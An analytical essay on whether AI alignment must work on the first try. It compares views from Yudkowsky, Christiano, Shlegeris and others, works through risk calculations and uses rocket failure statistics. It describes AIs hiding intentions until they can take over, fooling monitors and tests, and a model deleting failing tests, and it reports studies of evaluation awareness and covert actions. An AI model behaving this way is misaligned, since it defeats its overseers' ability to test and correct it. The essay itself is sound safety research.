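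This example doesn't support his reply very well, because the engineer has specific reasons for refusing, which Yudkowsky gives in a footnote. Water slows neutrons down as well as absorbing them, so it can also help the chain reaction. Operators can't add or remove it as quickly as they can drop in a boron rod, and it turns to vapour as the reactor heats up. An engineer who knew only that a reactor explosion is irreversible would know how confident they needed to be in a design, but not how likely this one was to fail, so they could not tell this bad design from a good one.

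Yudkowsky could answer that people don't understand AI well enough to have specific reasons either way, and that a good engineer would refuse to run a dangerous machine that nobody could show to be safe. This is a strong argument for not building a superintelligence yet, but it doesn't establish that one would almost certainly kill everyone, because a design that nobody has shown to be safe may still be safe. The argument may not even alarm the people who decide whether to build one, because, as another commenter notes, someone will eventually take a gamble if they keep the winnings and the whole human race bears the risk.

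Yudkowsky argues for the bold claim elsewhere, which answers the charge because he then doesn't have to rely on the modest claim to support it. MIRI's *The Problem* gives such an argument. It argues that AI won't stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. It concludes that extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with current methods. Each premise needs its own evidence. For example, MIRI notes that within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professional Go players to never losing one against the best. This supports the premise about ability, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals.

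Critics also need to be able to find the argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that people who worry about AI safety have no standard argument and no single text that critics can respond to. They wrote the article for the website of their company, Mechanize, whose work their critics say will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the debate. Their complaint is reasonable when aimed at a whole community, but less so when aimed at Yudkowsky, whose case they themselves take from his book with Soares.

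Other people who use the first-try claim can give this reply only if they also rely on that case. If someone says that people get only one try and will therefore almost certainly die, but then defends only the first part, it is fair to accuse them of a motte and bailey, whatever Yudkowsky has written elsewhere.

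## Testing whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

Yudkowsky, Christiano, Marks and Shlegeris all accept that nobody can repeat a failed critical try. They disagree about how far lessons from weaker systems will carry over to it. No experiment can settle this directly, because an experiment that fully reproduced the critical try would itself be the critical try. People have to judge from how well lessons have carried over so far, and from arguments about how the critical try differs from earlier tries.

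### Why there is a gap to cross

Developers train AI by letting a model act, grading what it does and adjusting it. *AGI Ruin* argues in points 10 to 14 that developers cannot do this with an AI whose bad actions would kill the graders, so they have to train it where even a misaligned AI could do little harm. Its good behaviour then has to persist where it could do great harm.

Developers could avoid the gap if some task were safe and easy enough to practise millions of times, yet powerful enough to protect the world from other people's AIs. Yudkowsky says in point 11 that nobody has found one. He thinks a powerful enough task would be on the scale of destroying every advanced graphics chip in the world, which nobody could practise by failing a thousand times. Christiano answers in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that early powerful AIs will probably learn small tasks with quick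 feedback and then combine these skills in large projects. Each skill would then be used in conditions close to its training, but the AI would still have to behave well across the whole project.

Lessons from weaker systems might not carry over for three reasons. A more intelligent AI has more options and more ways of thinking, so a fault that developers have corrected may return in another form. Researchers can try to provoke later faults early, but Yudkowsky doubts that every fault can be reproduced realistically in a weaker AI. His example is an AI that knows it could kill its developers and expects to gain nothing by waiting another month. Researchers could simulate this situation for a weaker AI and train it to refuse, but he expects such training to produce narrow fixes that would fail in a superintelligence. The staff would also face unfamiliar conditions, because they would have learned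 their habits on systems that couldn't kill them.

Yudkowsky's prediction that the patches would break depends on how training generalises. His main evidence is human evolution, which favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Christiano prefers the analogy of animal breeding, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks that people bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though the breeding might fail far beyond it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* adds that most people still want children, and many want children who are genetically their own. On this view, the trait evolution selected for survived a large change of conditions fairly well. That might still not be enough for an AI that could kill everybody.

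### The co-worker who becomes dictator

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the two sides of the gap Before and After. Before is the period when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and After is the period when it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone.

An online supplement to the book illustrates this with someone who is thinking of making their co-worker Bob dictator of the country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching, and they can still beat him up or refuse him the job. Bob has never been able to order the army to intimidate parliament, so the trial doesn't show whether he would.

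Soares had told the same story in 2023, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, where he also considers a way around the problem. With a good enough theory of how minds work, scientists could predict what an AI would think if it had a real chance to betray them, and could put it into a very similar state in the laboratory. He answers that the similarity would depend on the theory, which nobody would have tested under the conditions that matter. He compares this to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but would give wrong results for cargo sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

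The comparison also helps Soares's opponents, because the error in Newtonian mechanics grows gradually with speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, a moving clock runs slow by about half a percent. At nine tenths, it runs at less than half its normal rate. Engineers who sent each probe a little faster than the last would see the discrepancy growing and could look for a better theory before a mission failed. Soares says Newtonian mechanics is good enough to put a satellite into orbit, and he concludes that people should ask as little as possible of the first powerful AI.

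Smaller tests would not reveal the danger of a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere. Much of the disagreement about transfer is over whether the dangerous faults of AI are more like that danger or like Newton's error, which shows in a mild form first.

### Faults that wait for an opportunity

An AI that reasons about its chances might behave like the bomb even if its abilities grow smoothly. In a discussion of the book, one participant imagines an AI whose estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act when the estimate reaches 23 percent. For 22 days its developers see nothing wrong. If they trick it into believing that its chance is five points higher than it is, it will act on day 18, when its real chance is 18 percent. The developers will probably stop it and learn a great deal, but they will have run an 18 percent risk of disaster. They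 will still need a way to make an AI that doesn't act at 23 percent.

Greenblatt describes a similar difficulty in terms of ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIs can reliably hide their intentions from level 5 on some scale and can take over from level 8. Researchers can study only schemers below level 5, but their methods have to work up to level 8. Schemers just below level 5 would be the most informative, but researchers would miss many of them. In Greenblatt's version, the schemers are also willing to let a later model take over on their behalf, which makes waiting attractive. He calls the situation relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. One remedy he suggests is to deliberately create schemers with conflicting goals, so that they have more reason to take risks or accept deals.

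Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks such patience is unlikely. He argues that there will be many Bobs, first doing short coding tasks, then working as interns, and later managing other Bobs. Perhaps one will become mayor of a town and another governor of a province. A national dictatorship could be the first sign of trouble only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly while still being imperfect at everything else. Barak instead expects failures that grow in size, in the laboratory or in the world. He accepts that people might explain them away, but says humanity would then have had many chances to get alignment right and missed them all.

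Another participant replied that developers could catch and correct many schemers and still miss the one that matters. Even if they improve their monitoring, they can't find out whether it works on an AI capable of taking over until they have one. Kokotajlo also expects fairly continuous progress, but thinks it will be too fast for the warnings Barak expects. He doesn't expect any AI to seize its company's data centre, or persuade management to trust it, and then be caught before another AI takes over. If he expected several such incidents, he would agree that people would have several chances to learn.

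Some of the pessimism in this exchange is about companies. One participant describes a loop in which a company notices a fault, spends too little on it, and eventually applies a technique that makes it rarer. The model is then good enough to sell, the remaining misalignment is harder to detect, and the company builds a larger model. Here the company has failed to learn a lesson that was available from weaker systems. That might be just as deadly as having no lesson to learn, but more time or better regulation could help, whereas neither would help much if the lesson weren't there.

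### Continuous training and early deception

Christiano rejects the idea that alignment has to survive one large jump in intelligence. He says that no foreseeable way of building AI requires developers to align a weak system and then rely on the result in a far stronger one, because they can keep training a model as it becomes more capable and correct it at each level. When Shlegeris pressed a related point, Yudkowsky replied that even a dragon that grows up slowly has a first day on which it could burn the city down.

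Lessons from one AI are more likely to apply to the next if the two differ only slightly. People trust crash tests because the cars they drive are nearly identical to the ones that manufacturers crash. If each AI were that similar to its predecessor, the lack of a retry would be much less worrying. Continuous training can make the jumps in intelligence smaller, but it can't include a real opportunity to take over, because nobody would be left to correct an AI that took it. Developers can only simulate the opportunity, and the simulation has to convince an AI that may be smarter than they are.

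Christiano also disputes point 13, where Yudkowsky argues that many problems will stay hidden until after AIs have begun to deceive their developers. Christiano thinks researchers can study this kind of deception in advance, and that the hidden problems add little to the overall danger. He reasons that everyone dies anyway if researchers fail to solve deception, and that if they do solve it, they can study the remaining problems in AIs that no longer hide them.

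The argument works if researchers can tell that they have solved deception. Greenblatt notes that a method may seem to have removed scheming when it has only made the AI a little better at hiding it. Christiano himself accepts, in his list of agreements, that beyond some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all do well in training, because doing well preserves their influence. Researchers could then learn little about what an AI wants from its good behaviour in training.

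He is more confident that training will reveal what an AI can do. Developers constantly reward impressive work, so training selects against AIs that perform below their ability. This makes it harder for a model to conceal a large gain in ability for several generations. But a model could do its best at every task and still be waiting for a chance to take over.

### Wanting to take over and being able to

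Shlegeris made the most direct case against the transfer premise in a 2025 exchange with Yudkowsky. He agreed that conditions in which mistakes kill people differ from conditions in which they don't, but said the two might be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Anyone trying to show that a safety method will fail on AIs that can take over has to explain what about those AIs would make it fail, not just point out that nobody has tested it on them.

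His own answer is that AIs might by then be working against their developers, and the cunning that would let them take over would also let them hide their intention. He therefore asks when AIs will start wanting to take over and when they will become able to. He sees no strong reason for both to happen at about the same level of ability.

If AIs want to plot against people long before they can overpower humanity, researchers will have weak AIs that plot badly, and can test ways of making them stop. Individual people, for example, are clever enough to plot against others but not to overpower humanity. If the wish comes much later than the ability, there will be a period in which AIs are better than people at almost everything but aren't plotting against them, and people could use those AIs to prepare for the ones that will. The worst case is that the wish and the ability arrive together, or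 too close together for anyone to use the interval. Shlegeris called these arguments plausible but not very robust, and he still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 percent.

One participant objected that an early wish only replaces one gap with another, because researchers would learn to pacify AIs far weaker than people and the lesson would then have to hold for AIs far stronger. Another denied that the wish has to appear as a separate stage. This participant argued that present AIs may already have values with no place for human flourishing, but that these values would start to matter only when an AI could reflect on what it wanted and act on the answer, so researchers would have no plot to study before then.

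Yudkowsky answered with an example using invented numbers, in which two dozen things change between the safe conditions and the dangerous ones. Researchers notice natural early versions of twelve changes, and they imagine six more and produce them deliberately. Nobody anticipates the other six. He says everyone dies if two thirds of the researchers' solutions survive those six changes and a third fail.

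Someone pointed out that this assumes every solution is necessary. If three safeguards each have a two-thirds chance of surviving and fail independently, the chance of success is about 30 percent when all three have to work and about 96 percent when any one is enough. An engineer would try to design safeguards so that any one is enough. Whether they would fail independently is much less certain, since an AI that had learned to fool one monitor might fool the others in the same way.

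Shlegeris also asked why there should be two dozen changes, since machine learning doesn't normally produce so many large jumps. Yudkowsky mentioned AIs becoming cleverer than any person, AIs together becoming cleverer than humanity, each generation of AIs writing the next, and AIs gaining options they never had in training. These are real differences, but on a gradual path they needn't all come at once. When Yudkowsky asked whether anyone expected them to arrive comfortably, one at a time, while every earlier problem stayed fixed, Shlegeris said he didn't.

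Yudkowsky and Shlegeris came closest to agreeing on a test when they discussed failures in current systems. Yudkowsky observed that a version of Claude was deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code. Shlegeris thought this was a poor example of a surprise, because many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted for years that AIs would exploit flaws in how developers reward them. If developers found techniques that worked well against this behavior and then scaled up slowly and thoughtfully, he would expect the techniques to keep working through another tenfold increase in effective computing power.

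Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misaligned much more generally, and that a model can pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. He said he would worry if discoveries this strange came with every tenfold increase and researchers couldn't find them in weaker models even once they knew what to look for. He would then start to expect more of them at each later step. He didn't think this had happened often.

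Yudkowsky replied that what researchers could have discovered in weaker models is irrelevant, because people die from what researchers fail to discover. That is a good reply to anyone who is confident about how things will turn out. But Shlegeris was answering the claim that even very gradual progress would leave a dangerous gap. Whether the evidence was there to find matters a great deal to that claim, because if it was, more time and searching would help.

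### Letting earlier AIs do the research

The hope that AIs will solve alignment for people changes what has to carry over. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that people need to align only an AI about as capable as a good human researcher. That AI would align a slightly better one, which would align the next, so no system would have to align something vastly cleverer than itself.

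The first AI wouldn't have to be trustworthy with unlimited power. Suppose it reliably follows instructions on research projects that take a human expert a year. Developers could ask it to build a successor that is reliable on two-year projects, provided that building one is a one-year project. Many copies of the first AI might oversee the successor by grading it together, or by testing it on forecasting questions about past events whose answers only they have. At each stage, the AI does tasks much like those it was trained on. The critic also cites research in which models that had learned to follow instructions on a narrow task, such as answering questions in English, could then follow instructions about programming or in other languages. This is evidence that training can carry over to new subjects, although none of those models gained any power when the subject changed.

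Greenblatt has estimated how much work such AIs might do. He assumes the equivalent of three million AI workers running at about 50 times human speed, with a year of each worker's labour worth a year of a top expert's. He also assumes that a fifth of their effort goes to alignment. In two months, this would match roughly eight years of work by 10,000 leading human experts, and in six months it would match 25 years. The estimate assumes that the AIs are almost perfectly aligned, which he says could easily be false. He thinks there is around a 40 percent chance that AIs at this level would be scheming by default.

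Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be cleverer than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should trust such an AI until alignment is solved. The critic answers that thousands of reliable researchers of ordinary ability might be enough. A reader objected that the critic was assuming much of what needed to be shown, because a company can check automatically whether an AI has cheated on a programming task but has no such check for alignment research. In an early experiment with human feedback, an AI learned to make a simulated hand look as if it were holding a ball, because the people grading it couldn't see the difference. An AI might similarly learn to write alignment research that convinces its graders but is wrong.

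Soares expects AIs to be able to speed up the development of more powerful AI long before they can do much for alignment. Christiano instead expects that by the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, they will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Even if Christiano is right, companies would have to use the AIs for alignment research. A participant in the discussion of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* lists this need for restraint as one objection. Another is that AIs might become useful for alignment only after they are able to take over, in which case trusting them with the research would itself be the critical try.

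### Evidence from 2025

Two studies from 2025 found evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to tell when it is being tested, which affects how far people can trust tests of AI. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while the human comparison group scored 0.92.

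This study measured evaluation awareness, which people had predicted, in models that were not dangerous, as someone who rejects the transfer premise would hope. The result also makes other tests less informative. The study doesn't reproduce the critical case, because the researchers asked the models directly whether they were being evaluated, and the models had nothing to gain by hiding the answer. An AI planning to take over would have to notice the difference between a test and real use unprompted, but would need to be right about it only when it acted.

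In a second 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues taught OpenAI's model o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They then tested it for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, which shows that the training had carried over to quite different tasks.

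But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief reduced covert actions. They couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from better recognition of tests. Good results on unfamiliar test tasks are therefore weaker evidence of how a model would behave when it has an unfamiliar opportunity to act covertly outside a test. The study compares one model before and after training, so it doesn't show whether the same method would work on a much stronger successor.

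## Calculating how much the argument depends on the reading

Nobody can yet measure how far lessons from weaker systems will carry over to an AI that could kill everyone, but a simple model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose such an AI would have a 90 percent chance of failing its critical try if nobody had tested weaker systems first. Suppose also that its developers have time for ten rounds of safe testing, and that each round removes the same share of the remaining risk.

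If the rounds remove none of the risk, the chance of failure is still 90 percent after the tenth. If each round removes 10 percent of the remaining risk, the chance falls to 81 percent after the first round, about 73 percent after the second and about 31 percent after the tenth (0.9 × 0.9¹⁰). If each removes 30 percent, it falls to 63 percent after the first and about 2.5 percent after the tenth (0.9 × 0.7¹⁰).

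Suppose there is also a 30 percent chance of a fault that appears only at the critical try, perhaps because the AI has been waiting for a real opportunity. Safe tests can't reveal this fault, so they can't make it less likely. If it is independent of the other faults, the chance of avoiding both kinds is 0.975 × 0.7, or about 68 percent, which brings the risk of failure back up to about 32 percent.

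| What ten rounds of testing achieve | Chance of failure | Reading it illustrates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | The strong reading |
| Each removes 10% of the remaining risk | about 31% | The weak reading plus the transfer premise, because people learn too slowly |
| Each removes 30% of the remaining risk | about 2.5% | The weak reading without the transfer premise, if 2.5% is acceptable |
| Each removes 30%, but a further fault may appear only at the critical try | about 32% | The weak reading plus the transfer premise, because tests miss something |

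None of these cases allows a second attempt, so that fact alone can't determine whether the risk is 90 percent or 2.5 percent.

Whether a 2.5 percent risk is acceptable depends on what people stand to lose. If eight billion lives are at stake, it amounts to 200 million expected deaths. Someone who would accept a risk of at most one in a thousand would say that the lessons had still not carried over well enough. Reaching that level would take 20 rounds if each removed 30 percent of the remaining risk, and 65 if each removed 10 percent. At two months per round, that would be a little over three years in the first case and nearly eleven in the second.

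The 31 percent and 32 percent risks are nearly equal but call for different responses. Ten more rounds of the same testing would cut the 31 percent to about 11, but the 32 percent only to about 30, because nearly all of that risk comes from the fault that the tests can't reach. For the same reason, assuming a lower starting risk would barely reduce the 32 percent. If the risk before testing were 10 percent instead of 90, ten useful rounds could cut it to 0.3 percent, but with the extra fault the total would still be about 30 percent.

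People who think failure is almost certain therefore have to rely on faults that safe tests can't reach, unless they think testing achieves very little. A single such fault would need a chance of about 99 percent to bring the total to 99 percent. Several moderately likely faults could come close. For example, six independent ones at 30 percent each would bring the total to about 89 percent. Yudkowsky's example of six changes that nobody anticipates has roughly this form. The position is coherent, but anyone who holds it has to argue that there are many such faults or that they are likely.

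### Several critical tries

The model includes only one critical try, while Kokotajlo expects more. In his comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he imagines two critical tries, each with a one in three chance of failure. If they are independent, the chance of passing both is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, so the chance of failing at least once is 5/9, or about 56 percent.

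The tries may not be independent. If the outcome depends on whether one training method works, and developers use it both times, success the first time is evidence that the second try will succeed too. In the extreme case, where the first success guarantees the second, the total risk stays at one in three. The total risk could also exceed 5/9 if the second AI is much stronger and people have stopped checking.

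Kokotajlo's estimate of an 80 or 90 percent chance that the companies' current plans will fail also takes into account how poorly AI is understood, secrecy, and the race between companies, and he says he has no neat way of calculating it. If two independent tries must both succeed, these other problems would have to raise the chance of failure at each from 33 percent to between 55 and 68 percent to match his estimate. If the chance stayed at 33 percent, it would take four to six tries to reach the same total.

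If there are many tries, the chance of surviving them all depends heavily on how quickly the risk falls from one to the next. Suppose the chance of failure is 1/2 at the first try, 1/3 at the second and, in general, 1/(n+1) at try n. The chance of surviving the first n tries is then 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × n/(n+1), which simplifies to 1/(n+1). That is 10 percent after nine tries and 1 percent after 99. It keeps falling towards zero, so failure is certain in the long run even though each try is safer than the one before.

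If the chance of failure at try n is instead 1/(n+1)², it starts at 1/4 and falls to 1/9, then 1/16. The chance of surviving all of the first n tries is (n+2)/(2(n+1)), which is 75 percent after one try, 55 percent after nine, and never below 50 percent.

A commenter on the essay says that the chance of failure on the nth try has to shrink faster than 1/n for people to have any hope of avoiding disaster forever. That is nearly right. If the tries are independent and none is certain to fail, there is some chance of never failing exactly when the chances of failure add up to a finite total. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... stays below 1. Even a small constant risk is dangerous in the long run. At one in a thousand per try, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand tries is about 63 percent.

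If the risk started at Kokotajlo's one in three and halved with every try, the chance of surviving forever would be about 47 percent. The risk may fall more slowly than that because, according to Kokotajlo, the AIs that do the later research may share their company's optimism and secrecy, and at first they may not understand their own workings much better than people do.

But the tries would stop if people reached the handover to trustworthy AIs that Marks describes. If the chances of failure on the first three tries are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the handover comes after the third, people have a 25 percent chance of surviving, and the risk of any later try doesn't matter. Someone still has to judge whether the AIs deserve this trust. If that judgement has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of survival falls to 22.5 percent.

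### How often first attempts succeed elsewhere

Nobody has measured any of these chances for AI, but people have counted how often first attempts succeed in other fields. Rockets are especially well documented. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* lists the early flights of new orbital rockets since 2010. An article in The Space Review, an online magazine, starts with Sputnik, and The Aerospace Corporation (2019) counts small rockets separately.

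Other counts factor in developers' experience. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, published a *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) that compares experienced developers with operators who had never had a success. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) counts only American rockets whose developers already had at least five successful launches.

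| What the source counts | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maiden flights, 2010 to March 2025 (Slingshot) | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| Second flights of those rockets | 7 of 26 | 27% |
| Third flights of those rockets | 1 of 18 | 6% |
| First orbital attempts by rocket family, up to 2006 (The Space Review) | 21 of 48, plus 2 partial successes | 44% |
| First flights of small rockets (The Aerospace Corporation) | 4 of 11 | 36% |
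| First and second flights, 1980–2002, operators with no earlier success (FAA) | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| First and second flights, 1980–2002, experienced developers (FAA) | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| First and second flights of new or heavily modified rockets, 1980–2017, experienced American developers (Cross and Vesely) | 15 of 151 | 10% |

Nobody can return a rocket to the launch pad mid-flight, yet more than half of maiden flights succeed. The figures are good evidence against the idea that projects without a retry nearly always fail. They also show that experience helps.

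They are much less useful for predicting whether something new will succeed, because the prediction depends on which past launches one compares it with. The FAA and Cross and Vesely both report on experienced developers, but one failure rate is nearly three times the other. One reason is that Cross and Vesely include new versions of existing rockets, such as one with a different upper stage, which are less of a first try than an entirely new design. Another article in The Space Review argues that the earliest launches are also a poor guide to modern ones, because hardly anyone then knew how to build a space rocket.

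Small samples can also mislead. Seradata's *Analysis and Data*, an earlier article using the same launch database as Slingshot, suggested that new rockets were becoming more reliable. Three of 10 maiden flights since 2000 had failed, compared with half of those since 1990. The failure rate since 2010 has been 45 percent. If that had been the true rate all along, there would still have been about a 27 percent chance of three or fewer failures in ten flights.

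A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems. For a rocket with ten successes and no failures, the FAA's guide gives a reference value of 7 percent for the probability that the next flight fails. Engineers would need about 3,000 consecutive successful flights under the same conditions to be 95 percent confident that the risk per flight was below one in a thousand.

The fall from 45 percent to 6 percent over three flights partly reflects learning. But some developers never flew their rocket again after it failed, so the rockets that reached a third flight were not a fair sample. For a rocket that keeps succeeding, Cross and Vesely estimate that the risk falls from about 13 percent to 7 percent after one flight and 1.3 percent after ten. The first flight removes about half of the remaining risk, while most of the later ones remove roughly a tenth. If AI testing follows the same pattern,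 assuming that every round removes 30 percent is too optimistic. AI developers also can't rehearse the critical try in full, whereas rocket engineers learned from complete flights.

The rates also depend on how much failure developers are willing to accept. In March 2025, the Spectrum rocket built by the German company Isar flew for about 30 seconds before falling into the Norwegian Sea. Isar's chief executive called the flight "a great success". That attitude is reasonable for a company that can build another rocket. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft circular for launch operators, notes that developers who prefer to fail fast have more failures at first than those who try to remove every weakness before launch. People who knew that a failure would kill everyone might take far more care, unless competition prevented them.

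University-built satellites show the effect a deadline can have. *Reliving 24 Years in the Next 12 Minutes* (Swartwout, 2018) finds that about 40 percent of those launched between 1994 and 2017, most of them CubeSats, achieved none of their main objectives. Excluding satellites lost in launch failures, that failure rate was about 65 percent at ordinary universities and 25 percent at those their governments had designated as national centres for spacecraft engineering. Many of the ordinary universities were beginners, and most never built a second satellite. Smithsonian Magazine puts a builder's chance of success with a first spacecraft at 50/50, and *CubeSat/Small Satellite Lessons Learned* (Nugent, 2017) also reports low success rates among first-time university builders.

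Universities that kept building satellites improved. Swartwout thinks student projects often fail because the students run out of time to test the whole satellite. The rocket launches on schedule whether or not they are ready, so they cut tests when problems arise. An AI company that fears its competitors might also cut tests.

A project that needs several first attempts to all succeed has worse odds than any one of them. The former aerospace engineer gives clever but reckless engineers a 6 to 12 percent chance of building a working upper stage and a 2 to 4 percent chance of building a working lander. Multiplying the two gives them roughly a 0.3 percent chance of landing a probe on the Moon or Mars. These are one person's guesses, but they show how someone can be gloomy about a whole project without thinking that any part of it is impossible.

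Success rates for rockets and satellites can't substitute for the missing figure for AI. Engineers understand the physics of rockets much better than AI researchers understand their models, and a rocket can't detect that it is being tested, as an AI might. Even if AI developers matched the 10 percent failure rate of experienced American rocket developers, a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would be far too high.

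### What each reading recommends

On the strong reading, safety tests can't reduce the initial 90 percent, so a pause in development would be useful for theory but not for more testing. Someone who holds the strong reading and believes AI is safe by default might go ahead anyway, but would have no experimental evidence for that belief.

The weak reading alone is a reason to decide what risk is acceptable before the critical try, since nobody will be able to correct the decision afterwards. It doesn't establish whether the risk is acceptable now. To find out, people need to know how much each round of testing achieves. Developers could record a prediction of how well a safety method will work on the next, stronger model, then check it. A series of accurate predictions would be a reason for confidence, though not about faults that appear only at the critical try.

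If lessons carry over well, the best policy is to go slowly and keep testing until the risk is low enough. If each round removes 30 percent of the remaining risk, the first round lowers the risk by 27 percentage points and the tenth by only about one. If a round took a month, a month's delay would remove 30 percent of the risk and a year's delay nearly 99 percent. Kokotajlo thinks a company about to start an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, would never pause for a year but might reluctantly agree to a month. With these invented numbers, a month's pause would leave the risk at 63 percent.

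If the transfer premise is true, nobody should go ahead yet, but what they should do in the meantime depends on why the lessons are insufficient. More time helps if people are learning slowly, but if the tests can't detect some of the faults, more of the same testing is nearly useless, and people need better tests or another kind of preparation. Marks lists several kinds of preparation that don't require access to weaker AIs, including conceptual research on alignment, campaigning to slow AI down, and making people more intelligent without using AI. He notes that Yudkowsky says more about these than about work with weaker systems.

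### Making a try less novel or less critical

Kokotajlo's two remedies are meant to reduce the risk that remains after ordinary testing. One is to make the critical try less of a first try by running more realistic tests that the AI can't recognise as tests. In the case that ends at 32 percent, if such tests halved the chance of an undetected fault from 30 percent to 15, the total risk would fall to about 17 percent. Ten more ordinary rounds would reduce it far less.

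The FAA's draft circular shows how one might judge whether a try is similar enough to earlier ones. Launch operators can give each past flight a weight between 0 and 1 based on its relevance to the next. A much larger stage, a new type of engine, or a combination of stages that have never flown together may make past flights less relevant, but a new joint design or a small change to the guidance software shouldn't. AI developers could likewise decide how much weight to give each earlier model's good behaviour before relying on it.

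They would also need to know how much similarity is enough. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that people may disagree about how the chance of success rises as a try becomes more like earlier ones. If even fairly similar tries often fail, tests will have to come very close to the real situation. Another reader, who had seen no techniques work very well on current models, asked Kokotajlo which ones he had in mind.

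The other remedy is to make it easier to recover from a failed first try. In the failure that Kokotajlo fears, an AI pretends to be aligned, gives its successor the same values, and takes over first the company and then the world. Several layers of monitoring might catch it before the last step. Developers could also offer to pay AIs for cooperating, so that a misaligned AI would have something to lose by attempting a takeover. If these measures made half of all failures recoverable, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 32 percent to about 16 percent.

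Using both remedies would lower it to about 9 percent, even if people retried at the same odds after every failure they recovered from. This assumes that monitoring works as well against the undetected faults as against the others. It may not, because an AI that can fool the tests may also fool the monitors.

On the strong reading, people would still learn nothing about the critical try from more realistic tests. Making the try less critical might help even then, but people would have to rely on monitoring they couldn't usefully test in advance. Kokotajlo thinks good international rules could make tests more realistic and the try less critical.

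### Restating the claim in probabilities

Marks states his view without the phrase "first try". He says that the chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability is "importantly" sensitive to preparation with less capable AIs. He means that a forecast would be substantially worse if it left out this preparation.

Preparation, as he uses the word, includes running safety tests, researching how to align and control weaker systems, making the world harder to attack, and getting as much useful work as possible out of weaker AIs.

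Anyone who uses the first-try claim could follow his example by stating:

- the level of capability they have in mind
- the chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at that level if nobody prepares with weaker AIs
- the chance with the preparation they actually expect
- how many such levels there will be before AIs can be trusted with the rest
- the highest risk they would accept

Suppose someone says that alignment must work on the first try, so testing current models is pointless. In Marks's terms, this might become "The chance of catastrophe is 90 percent whether or not anyone tests current models." A listener can then ask why the tests would make no difference. Someone who wants to delay superintelligence might instead say, "Even with the tests I expect, the chance would be 30 percent, and I would accept one in a thousand." The listener could respond by defending the tests or arguing for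 a different limit, but pointing out that tests teach people something would not help.

The numbers would mostly be guesses, so it is more honest to give a range than a single figure. Even wide ranges can show what people disagree about. If one person puts the risk after testing at 1 to 5 percent and another at 60 to 95 percent, they probably disagree about how well lessons carry over, or about how dangerous the AI would have been without them. If both say 5 percent but only one wants to go ahead, they disagree about how much risk to accept.

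Another commenter suggests replacing talk of "one-shotness" with a comparison to a Mars probe. A pessimist would then argue that a superintelligence built with near-future knowledge is more likely to be misaligned than a probe is to explode, and conclude that humanity would probably die. This is clearer than the slogan, but the conclusion requires the chance of misalignment to be above one half. If one probe in five exploded, a superintelligence could be more likely to fail than a probe and still probably be aligned.
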